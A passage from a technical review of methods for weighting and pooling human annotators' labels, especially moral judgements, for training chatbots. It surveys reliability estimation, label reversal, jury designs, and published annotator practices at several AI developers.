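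They tested the rule on 490 items: questions about state capitals and general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Shared background knowledge can mislead a majority, as it did with the artworks. Few artworks are expensive, so people tend to guess low. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

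None of the 490 items was a moral question. Experimental philosophers have tried a related method on moral vignettes to encourage honest answers rather than to find correct ones. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced that method, which rewards people whose answers are more common than predicted. Under its assumptions, someone with a minority view earns the most on average by reporting it truthfully. Testing the surprisingly popular rule on ethical labels would require questions whose answers can be established independently of the annotators, such as what a professional code requires.

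The rule can also favour a misinformed minority. Suppose the father has agreed that his daughter may know the diagnosis, so telling her is acceptable. Two annotators wrongly believe that his consent must be in writing, and they realise that few others believe this. With the same votes and predictions as before, "harmful" wins again, this time wrongly. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can fail when the evidence is misleading. If annotators disagree because of their values, a surprisingly popular answer may show only that people underestimated how many others hold that view. A group could also win dishonestly by predicting little support for its own answer, though rewarding accurate predictions would discourage this.

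A developer could turn the rule into a weight by estimating each annotator's competence as the share of items on which they chose the surprisingly popular answer. When the rule picks the wrong answer, this would raise the weight of annotators who chose it.

### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

None of these methods uses annotators' reasons for their labels. The simplest way to record reasons is to have annotators choose from a list. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators who judged an action wrong chose from ten principles, including harm, honesty, keeping promises and freedom. But choosing a principle does not show whether the annotator applied it well.

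The criteria in *MoReBench* measure how well someone reasons. For each case, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and a second reviewed them. Reasoning gains points for meeting a desirable criterion or avoiding an undesirable one, and loses points for the opposite. The score is the total divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose the criteria for the doctor's case are noticing the father's refusal (+3), considering the daughter's needs (+2) and inventing a legal duty to tell her (−3). An annotator who notices the refusal, ignores the daughter's needs and invents no duty scores (3 − 2 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

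Eleven experts wrote the reasoning, about 500 words per piece, for the test described earlier, in which good arguments for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55. This small gap is encouraging, but with only 30 cases, the data are also compatible with a real gap of nearly 0.1. The criteria also separated reasoning that experts had written to be of low, medium or high quality.

A developer could ask annotators to explain their verdicts on some test cases, score the explanations against *MoReBench*'s criteria, and base each annotator's weight on their average score. *MoReBench* did not test this, since it used the criteria to evaluate language models. The scores are not probabilities of being right, so the developer would need to check how they relate to accuracy before using them in the log-odds formula. A simpler approach would be to exclude annotators with very low scores and give moderately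 more weight to those with high ones.

Under such a scheme, a principled dissenter would keep their influence, while someone who always answered "no" would have to explain why. A bigot would lose marks for ignoring the interests of the people affected, if the experts had included a criterion for this. But the scheme would favour articulate people over those with good judgement who write poorly, and annotators could ask a chatbot to write their reasons. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, which is why *MoReBench* reports a second score corrected for length.

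Marking would be cheaper if a language model did it. In one test, the model that *MoReBench* used as a judge was almost as accurate as the most accurate model and cost $1.91 instead of $156. But its F1 score against human marking was about 76 out of 100, so a developer should check its marks before using them to decide how much someone's judgement counts.

### Choosing the jury

A developer can choose weights openly instead of inferring them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the developer assigns seats on a jury to groups of annotators. The researchers used the same social media dataset as Dutta and colleagues, in which 17,280 annotators rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and gave details such as their gender, race and politics.

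Like a film recommender, the system uses the text of a new comment, each annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to to predict how that annotator would rate the comment. It then fills the jury's seats with annotators drawn at random from the chosen groups, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with many different juries. The verdict is the median of these averages. The developer also sees how many juries would have decided otherwise and the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

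Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Compared with the original dataset, their juries gave 2.9 times as much representation to non-White people and 31.5 times as much to non-binary people. This changed the classification of 14% of comments, but the study had no independent standard for deciding whether the new classifications were better. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one rating for everyone.

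For questions about medical confidentiality, a developer could give ethicists seven of twelve seats, and their shared view would usually prevail. The developer would need at least seven ethicists, because one person can't fill two seats on the same jury. The allocation of seats can also vary by topic, so that doctors have more influence over professional duties than over whether advice sounds callous.

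The quality of the system's results depends on which jurors the developer chooses and how well the system predicts what they would say. Taking the median limits the error if the system mispredicts a few jurors, but not if it makes the same mistake about most of them. Good predictions of individual labels also don't guarantee good pooled ones, as Ren and colleagues found with moral tweets.

### Asking which value is wiser

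In the moral graph, the participants make this choice. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to three difficult requests. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews produced "values cards", which describe what a person thinks a good response should take into account. For the girl's request, one card might list whether the response helps her make her own choice, and another whether it helps her find people with more life experience.

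Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that situation. Each judgement became a link in a graph, pointing from one value to the wiser one. A value that few people mentioned at first can therefore rank highest if others judge it wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues report that this often happened with values from people who had relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, even though nobody had designated them as experts.

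In the confidentiality case, an ethicist might suggest helping the daughter prepare for her role as a carer without overriding her father's choice. Crowdworkers who first believed that families have a right to know might accept this as wiser. If they didn't, the ethicist's view would not prevail. The method gives weight to values rather than to annotators, but it still depends on people agreeing after they have seen the alternatives.

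Most participants (89%) thought the final graph was fair. This supports using the method when labels are meant to have authority, but people can still reach a mistaken conclusion through a procedure they consider fair. The chatbot's questions may also have influenced which values people expressed. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, leaving that to future work.

### Dissenters, careless workers and spammers

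The table shows how much influence each method would give three kinds of annotator. "High" means about as much as the best annotators get, and "low" means little or none. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment comparing them. They assume the developer corrects the repeated-question scores for guessing and uses the surprisingly popular rule to estimate competence.

| Method | Principled dissenter | Careless worker who answers at random | Spammer who always gives the same answer |
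|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels from other labels | High if ten labels reveal the principle | Low | Usually high |
| Repeated questions | High | Low | High, unless some questions are reversed |
| Surprisingly popular rule | High if the dissent is more common than expected | Low | Depends on how often that answer wins |
| Scored reasons | High if the reasons are good | Low | Low, unless a chatbot writes the reasons |
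| Jury learning | Depends on the seats for their group | Same as others in their group | Same as others in their group |
| Moral graph | High if others find their value wiser | Full vote when comparing values | Full vote when comparing values |

Fixed-answer spammers matter in practice, since they were the kind that stood out in the real data Fleisig and colleagues examined. Jury learning and the moral graph need a separate check to remove them. Repeating questions, some with reversed wording, would do so cheaply and catch careless workers too, but it would leave the bigot in the pool along with most principled dissenters. The developer could then ask for reasons on the outputs that still divided the annotators, where the extra cost of marking the reasons would be easiest to justify.

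## Training experiments: what weighted labels do to the model

These methods affect a chatbot only when a developer trains it on the weighted labels. The developer can use the weights to choose one label for each item, or keep every annotator's label and give some more influence on the model than others. Researchers have recently tried both, mostly on small language models.

### How a weight changes an annotator's pull

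Training data for chatbots often consists of choices between two outputs. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, gives each output a reward r. The probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability is 0.5 if the rewards are equal and 0.73 if A's reward is one point higher. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it.

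This formula assumes that all annotators follow the shared ranking equally closely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension that gives annotator j a parameter β_j:

P_j(A over B) = σ(β_j × (r_A − r_B))

An annotator with a high β nearly always picks the output with the higher reward, and one with a β of zero picks at random. A negative β means that the annotator tends to pick the output with the lower reward. The developer trains the reward model by minimising

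Loss = −Σ ln σ(β_j × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

over all the recorded choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the same kind of loss without a separate reward model. In place of the reward, it uses the logarithm of how much likelier the language model has become to give an output since this training began, multiplied by a constant.

Suppose output A tells the doctor to respect the father's refusal, output B tells the doctor to inform the daughter, and the reward model scores A one point higher. The table shows how much one choice raises or lowers that lead.

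| β | Chance of choosing A | Push on A's lead if the annotator chooses A | Push if the annotator chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.73 | +0.27 |

When an annotator with a β of 2 chooses B, the label pushes the model toward B 16 times as strongly as the same choice from an annotator with a β of 0.2. In the last row, choosing B increases A's lead because the formula treats this annotator's choices as evidence for the opposite answer.

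A developer who doesn't know β can estimate it during training. Choosing B then also lowers the annotator's β, because it contradicts the reward model's current ranking. Annotators therefore gain influence when their labels match the model's rankings, which come partly from its earlier training and partly from the pool. Liu and colleagues also warn that one fixed β can be too simple, since the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others.

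A simpler method multiplies the loss for each choice by a fixed weight, which is how the repeated-question scores described earlier would enter training.

### One expertise value per annotator

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimated annotators' expertise while fine-tuning Flan-T5, a family of language models, in sizes of up to 780 million parameters. Their method applies to questions with a fixed list of K answers rather than to comparisons. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

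P(label) = e × P_model(label) + (1 − e) / K

where e is the annotator's expertise, from 0 to 1. The method learns e and the model together, from the labels and the annotators' identities.

The researchers first took five multiple-choice datasets with right answers, on common sense and biomedicine, and simulated three unreliable annotators who each gave the right answer at a set rate. Each question received one label. *REALM* beat ordinary training on the same labels in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 percentage points on average.

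In the hardest configuration, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. The method ranked the annotators correctly on every dataset. With four possible answers, it usually estimated the good annotator's expertise at close to 0.9. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two possible answers, it estimated 0.28. A developer who mistook that figure for a competence would calculate a log-odds weight of −0.94 and reverse the best annotator's labels. Under the mixture formula, an expertise of 0.28 implies a competence of 0.28 + 0.72/2 = 0.64. That gives a weight of 0.58, still far below the 2.20 that matches the annotator's true competence of 0.9. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that training needs only relative reliability, and they advise against reading the values as accuracy rates. The same caution applies to the many ethical labels that have only two options.

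Even so, the largest model reached 76% accuracy on PIQA in this configuration, compared with 26% for ordinary training. The labels alone can't explain this, because with two possible answers the two bad annotators look like experts on the reversed answers. The most likely explanation is that Flan-T5 could already answer many of the questions correctly. When the researchers made the expertise values adjust slowly, the medium-sized model's accuracy fell to about 40%, worse than guessing, because it learned the wrong answers before it could discount the annotators who gave them. In a separate test, where all three annotators labelled every question, training on Dawid-Skene labels reached 35% accuracy and *REALM* reached 65%.

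Using a model's prior knowledge of physics to identify which annotators understand physics works well, but on an ethical question the same process would favour annotators who share the model's initial opinions.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowdworkers, including some who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the answer key and the 150 who agreed least. Trained on all of these workers' labels, the medium-sized model reached 93.5% accuracy with *REALM*, 91.6% with Dawid-Skene labels and 84.9% with majority vote. This is better evidence for ethical labels than the simulations are, but choosing the two extremes made reliability unusually easy to detect. The answer key also rests on human judgement, so a careful worker with a stricter idea of what counts as an attack would look unreliable.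 On a dataset about emotions, whose trained raters were all of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

### More force for agreed comparisons

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to comparisons of chatbot answers. Each annotator could prefer either answer or call a tie. They removed the comparisons that the method classified as ties, then weighted the rest in training by how much the reliable annotators agreed.

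To calculate the force, they take P, the reliability-weighted share of annotators who prefer one answer, leaving out those who called a tie. They then compute

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

s = 1 − H

force = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where H measures disagreement and λ sets how sharply the force responds to agreement. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, H is 0.97 and, with λ equal to 1, the force is 0.51. If they are unanimous, it is 0.88. DPO's loss for each comparison is multiplied by this number, so a divided comparison that survives the removal of ties still has more than half the force of a unanimous one.

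The experiments used two datasets labelled by real people. MultiPref has 227 annotators, including domain experts. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. They used only judgements of helpfulness, which have no answer key, and measured success by how often the trained model's answers beat a reference model's on a benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref and tested on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

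| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Agreement-based force without the reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates without the agreement-based force | 45.4% |
| Both | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from inferring the labels and removing ties. The method also improved most of the other results, but Qwen2.5 7B, for example, dropped from 78.2% to 77.1% in the same test. These figures show that the training can make a chatbot's answers more appealing, but not that the annotators with high scores were better judges. Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons.

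### Different uses of the rating scale

Some annotators disagree because they use a rating scale differently. One may rate everything between 40 and 60 out of 100, while another uses the whole range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has finished training, by fitting a line for each annotator:

predicted rating = a × reward + b

The slope a measures how widely the annotator spreads their ratings, and b measures how generous they are. A line fitted to few ratings is imprecise, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average annotator's. The individual estimate gets a weight of ω = τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much annotators really vary and V is the uncertainty of that estimate. If τ² and V are equal and someone appears to rate 20 points below average, the method corrects for 10 points.

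Raj used real annotators and no answer key. He aimed to predict each person's own ratings, so dissenters did not count as unreliable. Compared with using one line for everybody, the method reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6% for the chatbot ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM and by 9.7% for the harm ratings in PluriHarms. It did not work with every reward model. In separate tests on ratings of how coherent answers were, it more than doubled the error for two models.

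The correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged as long as an annotator's slope is positive, so it can't turn a bad moral ranking into a good one. It can change the size of the differences between rewards, which affects later training. It also can't distinguish strictness from an unusual use of the scale. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of responses a 2 would appear to have a low baseline, although the interview revealed a principle about disclosure.

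The method improved predictions for 71.9% of annotators and worsened them for 28.1%. Predictions for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority annotators when rare, extreme views matter to a decision.

### Reversing an annotator's labels

A developer can learn from an annotator who is nearly always wrong by reversing their labels, as the negative log-odds weights described earlier do. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train simulated robots from comparisons of their behaviour. The method learns a signed trust value for each annotator, which works like β in the extended Bradley-Terry model. Training follows the annotator's choices if the value is positive, ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative.

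The researchers simulated all the annotators and knew the true reward for each task. In one robot-arm task, three annotators were reliable and a fourth preferred the worse behaviour. The weighting method reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained directly on the true reward and near zero for a method that treated all annotators equally. In a walking task with few comparisons, replacing an annotator who guessed with one who reliably opposed the goal raised the average reward from 263 to 533.

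A model with every reward and every trust value reversed fits the choices equally well, as in the earlier example of reversed reliabilities. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting with equal trust in all annotators and equal reward for all behaviours, so that the majority determines which of the two solutions the method reaches. In tests without a robot, the method found the right solution in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but never with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. When the rewards started at large random values instead, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to 36%.

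Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let the language model itself help decide which labels to doubt. If the model gives probability p to the annotator's choice being the better one, and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then moves p towards w, and the annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their labels. Suppose an ethicist starts with a reliability of 0.9 but always chooses answers that the model gives a probability of 0.05. Each label gets a w of 0.32, so it still pulls the model towards the ethicist's answer, but weakly. If the model's probabilities stay the same, the ethicist's reliability falls to 0.32 after one full update and 0.02 after two. Once it is below 0.5, each label pushes the model away from the ethicist's answer. The researchers updated reliability more gradually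 in their training.

With labels from MultiPref's real annotators, this method raised Llama 3 8B's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1% on another benchmark. There was again no answer key. In a separate test with planted errors, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, but the test treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust incorrect labels. They report no such failure with the models they used, which were already trained to follow instructions.

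### Why planted noise is an easier problem

In experiments with planted noise, researchers change some of the labels that they treat as correct and test whether a method can undo the changes. This guarantees that there is a reference answer to recover. The planted errors usually have no common cause, so a method can succeed by finding the labels that break the pattern. On an ethical question, such a label may come from the only annotator who noticed a relevant fact, such as a patient's refusal, and the method may mistake it for an error.

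Even the harder noise in the *REALM* simulations gave each annotator a separate rule for making mistakes rather than a shared false belief. Of these tests, the signed-trust test with three adversaries came closest to a shared error, and the method failed every time. The six crowdworkers with a mistaken belief about families would have the same advantage over the two ethicists as the adversaries had in that test.

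Close cases are difficult even without shared errors. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a weight for each comparison instead of each annotator. They prove a limit on how well any method can tell from a single choice whether someone reversed the label. If reversed and correct labels are equally common and the true difference in reward is d, the lowest possible error rate is

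1 / (1 + e^|d|)

That is 2% when one answer leads by four points, 27% when it leads by one, and 50% when the two are equally good. The limit applies even if the method has access to the true rewards. A developer with only one label on a finely balanced moral question is therefore unlikely to find out whether the annotator made a mistake.

Luo and colleagues tested their method by reversing 10% to 30% of the labels in a language model's training data. The model's performance did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew, and it outperformed a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. Removing the reversed labels can't fully explain that advantage, since the unaltered data contained none.

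A test on a value-laden task with real annotators found much less benefit. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to recognise sexist posts, using 5,536 posts each labelled by six people. Ordinary DPO on the majority labels gave an F1 score of 0.821. Adding a second copy of every post on which at least five annotators agreed raised the score to 0.826, a difference well within chance. Training on half the posts, drawn from those with the most reliable labels, gave 0.819, and training on a random half gave 0.814, again no significant difference. The method weighted posts rather than people, so these results don't rule out a benefit from better estimates of annotators' competence.

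### Contested questions and consistent dissenters

Giving less weight to contested comparisons can leave a chatbot with the least training on the questions where guidance matters most. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, using reliability to infer labels raised the share of comparisons judged to be ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, and all the ties dropped out of training. If the same thing happened with ethical labels, the comparisons about the daughter's phone call might be among the first to drop out. Users would still ask such questions, and the chatbot would answer by extending what it had learned from easier ones.

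Huang and colleagues argue in their defence that a model trained at full weight on a three-to-two vote learns unjustified confidence. They add that their inferred preference is a statistical summary and "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But for every comparison that remains, training still makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Wang and colleagues' results give the defence some support. When they trained only on the 665 posts that had split the annotators three to three, the F1 score fell to 0.653, below the 0.724 of the model before training. Those posts had no majority, though, so any single label for them was arbitrary. The result is a good reason not to assign a single label to divided cases, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn anything useful from them.

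*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a similar boundary, between hateful and merely offensive posts. The paper suggests that collapsing disagreement into one label makes models overconfident where confidence is least justified, but stresses that its evidence covers one dataset and one family of models. Wang and colleagues propose letting the model abstain on doubtful posts so a person can decide. When the model answered only the half of the posts with the highest reliability scores, its accuracy reached 96.2%. But those scores used the annotators' actual agreement, which isn't available for a new post. With agreement predicted from the text, accuracy was 88.7%, barely better than the 87.9% achieved using the model's confidence alone.

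Reversing labels carries a different risk, because it treats an annotator who consistently dissents as one who mislabels on purpose. Suppose an ethicist judges 100 pairs of answers, disagreeing with the reward model on 60 about confidentiality and agreeing on 40 about theft. If the reward gap is one point in every pair, the best-fitting β is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. Training would then treat the ethicist's labels in favor of respecting a patient's refusal as evidence against respecting it, and would also reverse the 40 undisputed labels about theft. An ethicist who disagreed on only 30 of the 100 pairs would keep a positive β, so the risk is greatest in datasets that focus on contested cases.

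Some researchers defend discounting strong dissent, though not reversing it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for minority cultures but gives a minority's choices less weight the more strongly they conflict with a general reward model's scores. The rationale is that a large disagreement is more likely to be an error than a real cultural difference. That may hold for accidental clicks, but it fails if the culture's most distinctive values are also the ones furthest from the general model's.

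Some evidence suggests that moral disagreement often follows people's values. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) grouped moral judgements by the values behind them and found that most of the disagreement about an item disappeared within the groups. Sorting labels into smaller groups tends to reduce disagreement anyway, but the result fits poorly with the idea that dissent is mostly noise.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method should reverse labels only when annotators share an underlying objective. Where people hold legitimately different values, they write, reversal "could override valid preferences". A developer can prevent this by keeping β at or above zero. Training could then ignore a dissenter's labels but not reverse them, so the model would also learn nothing from real saboteurs.

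## Labelling in practice: how AI developers have screened and pooled annotators

The methods that AI developers have published are mostly simpler than the ones in these experiments. Developers choose whom to hire, then usually give equal weight to the labels of everyone they keep. Hiring is a crude form of weighting, because it gives some people a weight of one and everyone else zero.

### Two designs from 2022

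OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about how to select annotators. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. The researchers selected them on four criteria:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
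- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several outputs by overall quality
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, as rated by the researchers from 1 to 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

OpenAI used the last criterion to give the team a broad range of knowledge, since it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

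The researchers' own labels therefore served as the answer key. Coyne treats this kind of test as a sign that annotators are there to extend the developer's judgement. As a test of competence, it is limited by the researchers' own accuracy. If they answer 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a candidate who is always right would agree with them 85% of the time, while one who shares all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time. A candidate who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would agree only 71% of the time and miss the cut-off. Researchers might miss it too, since they agreed with one another 73% of the time in an earlier project on summarising text.

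Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. This group produced no training data but helped evaluate the finished models. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate, so screening was not needed to reach the same verdict about which model was better. This is weak evidence about ethical labels, though, because only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgement and about 7% contained sensitive content.

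Ouyang and colleagues gave no contractor's labels extra weight after hiring. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so there was nothing to pool. That person ranked four to nine outputs, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier, using a β of 1 for everyone. They divided the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine outputs did not count six times as much as a ranking of four. They suggested that members of a minority group might deserve more weight when a text disproportionately affects that group, but they did not try it.

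For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers mainly by reading their conversations with the chatbot, on the theory that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also be better judges. They did not use their own labels to select workers. In one task, the workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

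When Bai and colleagues later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, they agreed only about 63% of the time. Assuming everyone erred independently, the crowdworkers would have been right about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time, or about 75% if both groups were equally accurate. The researchers suspected that these examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model was also less accurate on them than on the full test set. The reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many people's labels averaged out some mistakes.

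Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that many workers share. The researchers had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If most workers did this, weighting workers by how often they agreed with each other would have favoured those who never checked the links.

Bai and colleagues gave equal weight to every comparison they kept, but some workers had more influence than others. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers also dropped comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference, which reduced the influence of workers who were often unsure.

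### Asking about one rule at a time

People may disagree about whether a response is harmful because they understand the word differently. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid this with Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Each participant received one rule at a time, tried to make Sparrow break it, then judged whether it had. A legal expert at the company advised on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice, so specialist knowledge shaped the questions without anyone's answers needing extra weight.

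To test this approach, the researchers had two new people rate each of 1,078 conversations for harm in general and for violations of specific rules. Agreement between raters was 0.37 for general harm and 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that learned the rules separately was also better at predicting violations than one that learned only whether a conversation had broken any of them.

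Raters can agree more without noticing more of what matters. When people tried to provoke harm in general, at least 19 of the conversations contained harms that none of the specific harm rules covered. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general rule to catch such cases. The developer also chose the rules, so a rater could apply one perfectly and still think it was bad.

For the classifier test, Glaese and colleagues counted a rule as broken if either of the two raters said so. Suppose each rater notices 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable conversations. If their errors are independent, this method catches 96% of violations but wrongly flags 19% of acceptable conversations.

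### Clinicians and physicians

More recently, developers have turned to domain specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of the models' responses and advised OpenAI on its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users with serious mental health problems, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

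The clinicians agreed about whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the low reliability of the three psychiatrists described earlier, because the measures are different. A choice between "desirable" and "undesirable" hides disagreements that a five-point scale would reveal, and raw agreement can be high by chance. Two clinicians who each called 80% of responses desirable at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI wrote guides to desired and undesired behaviour and had outside experts review them, so if the clinicians used these guides, some of their agreement may come from shared instructions. The announcement gives no rule for combining the ratings of clinicians who disagreed.

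According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed more than 700,000 responses, or roughly 2,700 each on average. If the physicians had labelled many of the same responses, that would be enough data to estimate each one's reliability on several topics and weight their labels individually.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed HealthBench, its medical benchmark, with 262 physicians in 60 countries, and describes it as 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Part of HealthBench uses 34 "consensus criteria", which several physicians endorsed. Requiring consensus keeps out one physician's eccentric standard, but may also exclude a sound one that few others know about.

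Physicians can endorse a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgements from 186 physicians. Typically two physicians judged each case, so counting their votes equally usually couldn't settle the 22.5% of cases on which they disagreed.

Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how a particular physician responded to it, or chance. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer would therefore gain little by giving less weight to the harshest or most lenient physicians.

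But leniency is different from competence. Two physicians who each say that 77% of responses meet the criteria would look equally lenient, even if one were right 95% of the time and the other 70%. The difference in their accuracy would be part of the unexplained 81.8%. A reliability model might detect that difference, because the published labels include an anonymous identifier for each physician.

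Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but developers can supply it. In the confidentiality case, stating whether the father is lucid could resolve a dispute that no weighting of annotators would settle correctly.

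### Adjudication as an all-or-nothing weight

When annotators disagree, a developer can ask another person to decide, a process called adjudication. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of a newer OpenAI benchmark, reports that three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases. For *MoReBench*, a second expert with a record of writing good criteria could add to or edit the first expert's criteria, and the research team then reviewed the result.

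If a single adjudicator has the final say, that person's label has an infinite weight on the items they decide. On items they never see, it has a weight of zero. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time, an adjudicator is right 90% of the time, and all three err independently. If the adjudicator decides only the yes-or-no questions on which the annotators disagree, the final labels are right with probability

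0.8² + (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.928

A majority vote among all three would produce the same labels, but adjudication is cheaper because the adjudicator reads only the 32% of items in dispute. If the developer instead discarded every disputed item, 94% of the remaining labels would be right, but the training data would lose the items that people found hardest to agree on.

With more annotators, giving the adjudicator infinite weight can be too much. Suppose four annotators outvote a fifth, all five have a competence of 0.8, and an adjudicator with a competence of 0.9 sides with the fifth. The odds still favour the four by 64 to 9, so the adjudicator would be overruling a label that has an 88% chance of being right.

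Adjudication also misses shared errors if it covers only disputes. In the earlier example, crowdworkers mislabel the same 30 of 100 outputs because of a false belief about families. If two of them label each output, they never disagree, and an ethicist who decides only disputed cases sees none of the 30. If the developer instead pairs each crowdworker with an ethicist, all 30 go to the adjudicator, and the result depends on whether the adjudicator shares the crowdworkers' belief.

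Some developers choose between annotators' labels at random. To test automated judges, *MoReBench* had two experts check whether responses met its criteria, then used one randomly chosen expert's labels as the ground truth. The experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, so the choice probably made little difference overall. But where they disagreed, one expert's label received all the weight regardless of either expert's competence.

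### Opinions from the public and advice from experts

OpenAI has published an exact formula for pooling opinions from the public. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what a chatbot should do when users raise contested subjects, such as universal basic income. Participants rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. When a response meets a criterion, its score changes by

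average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

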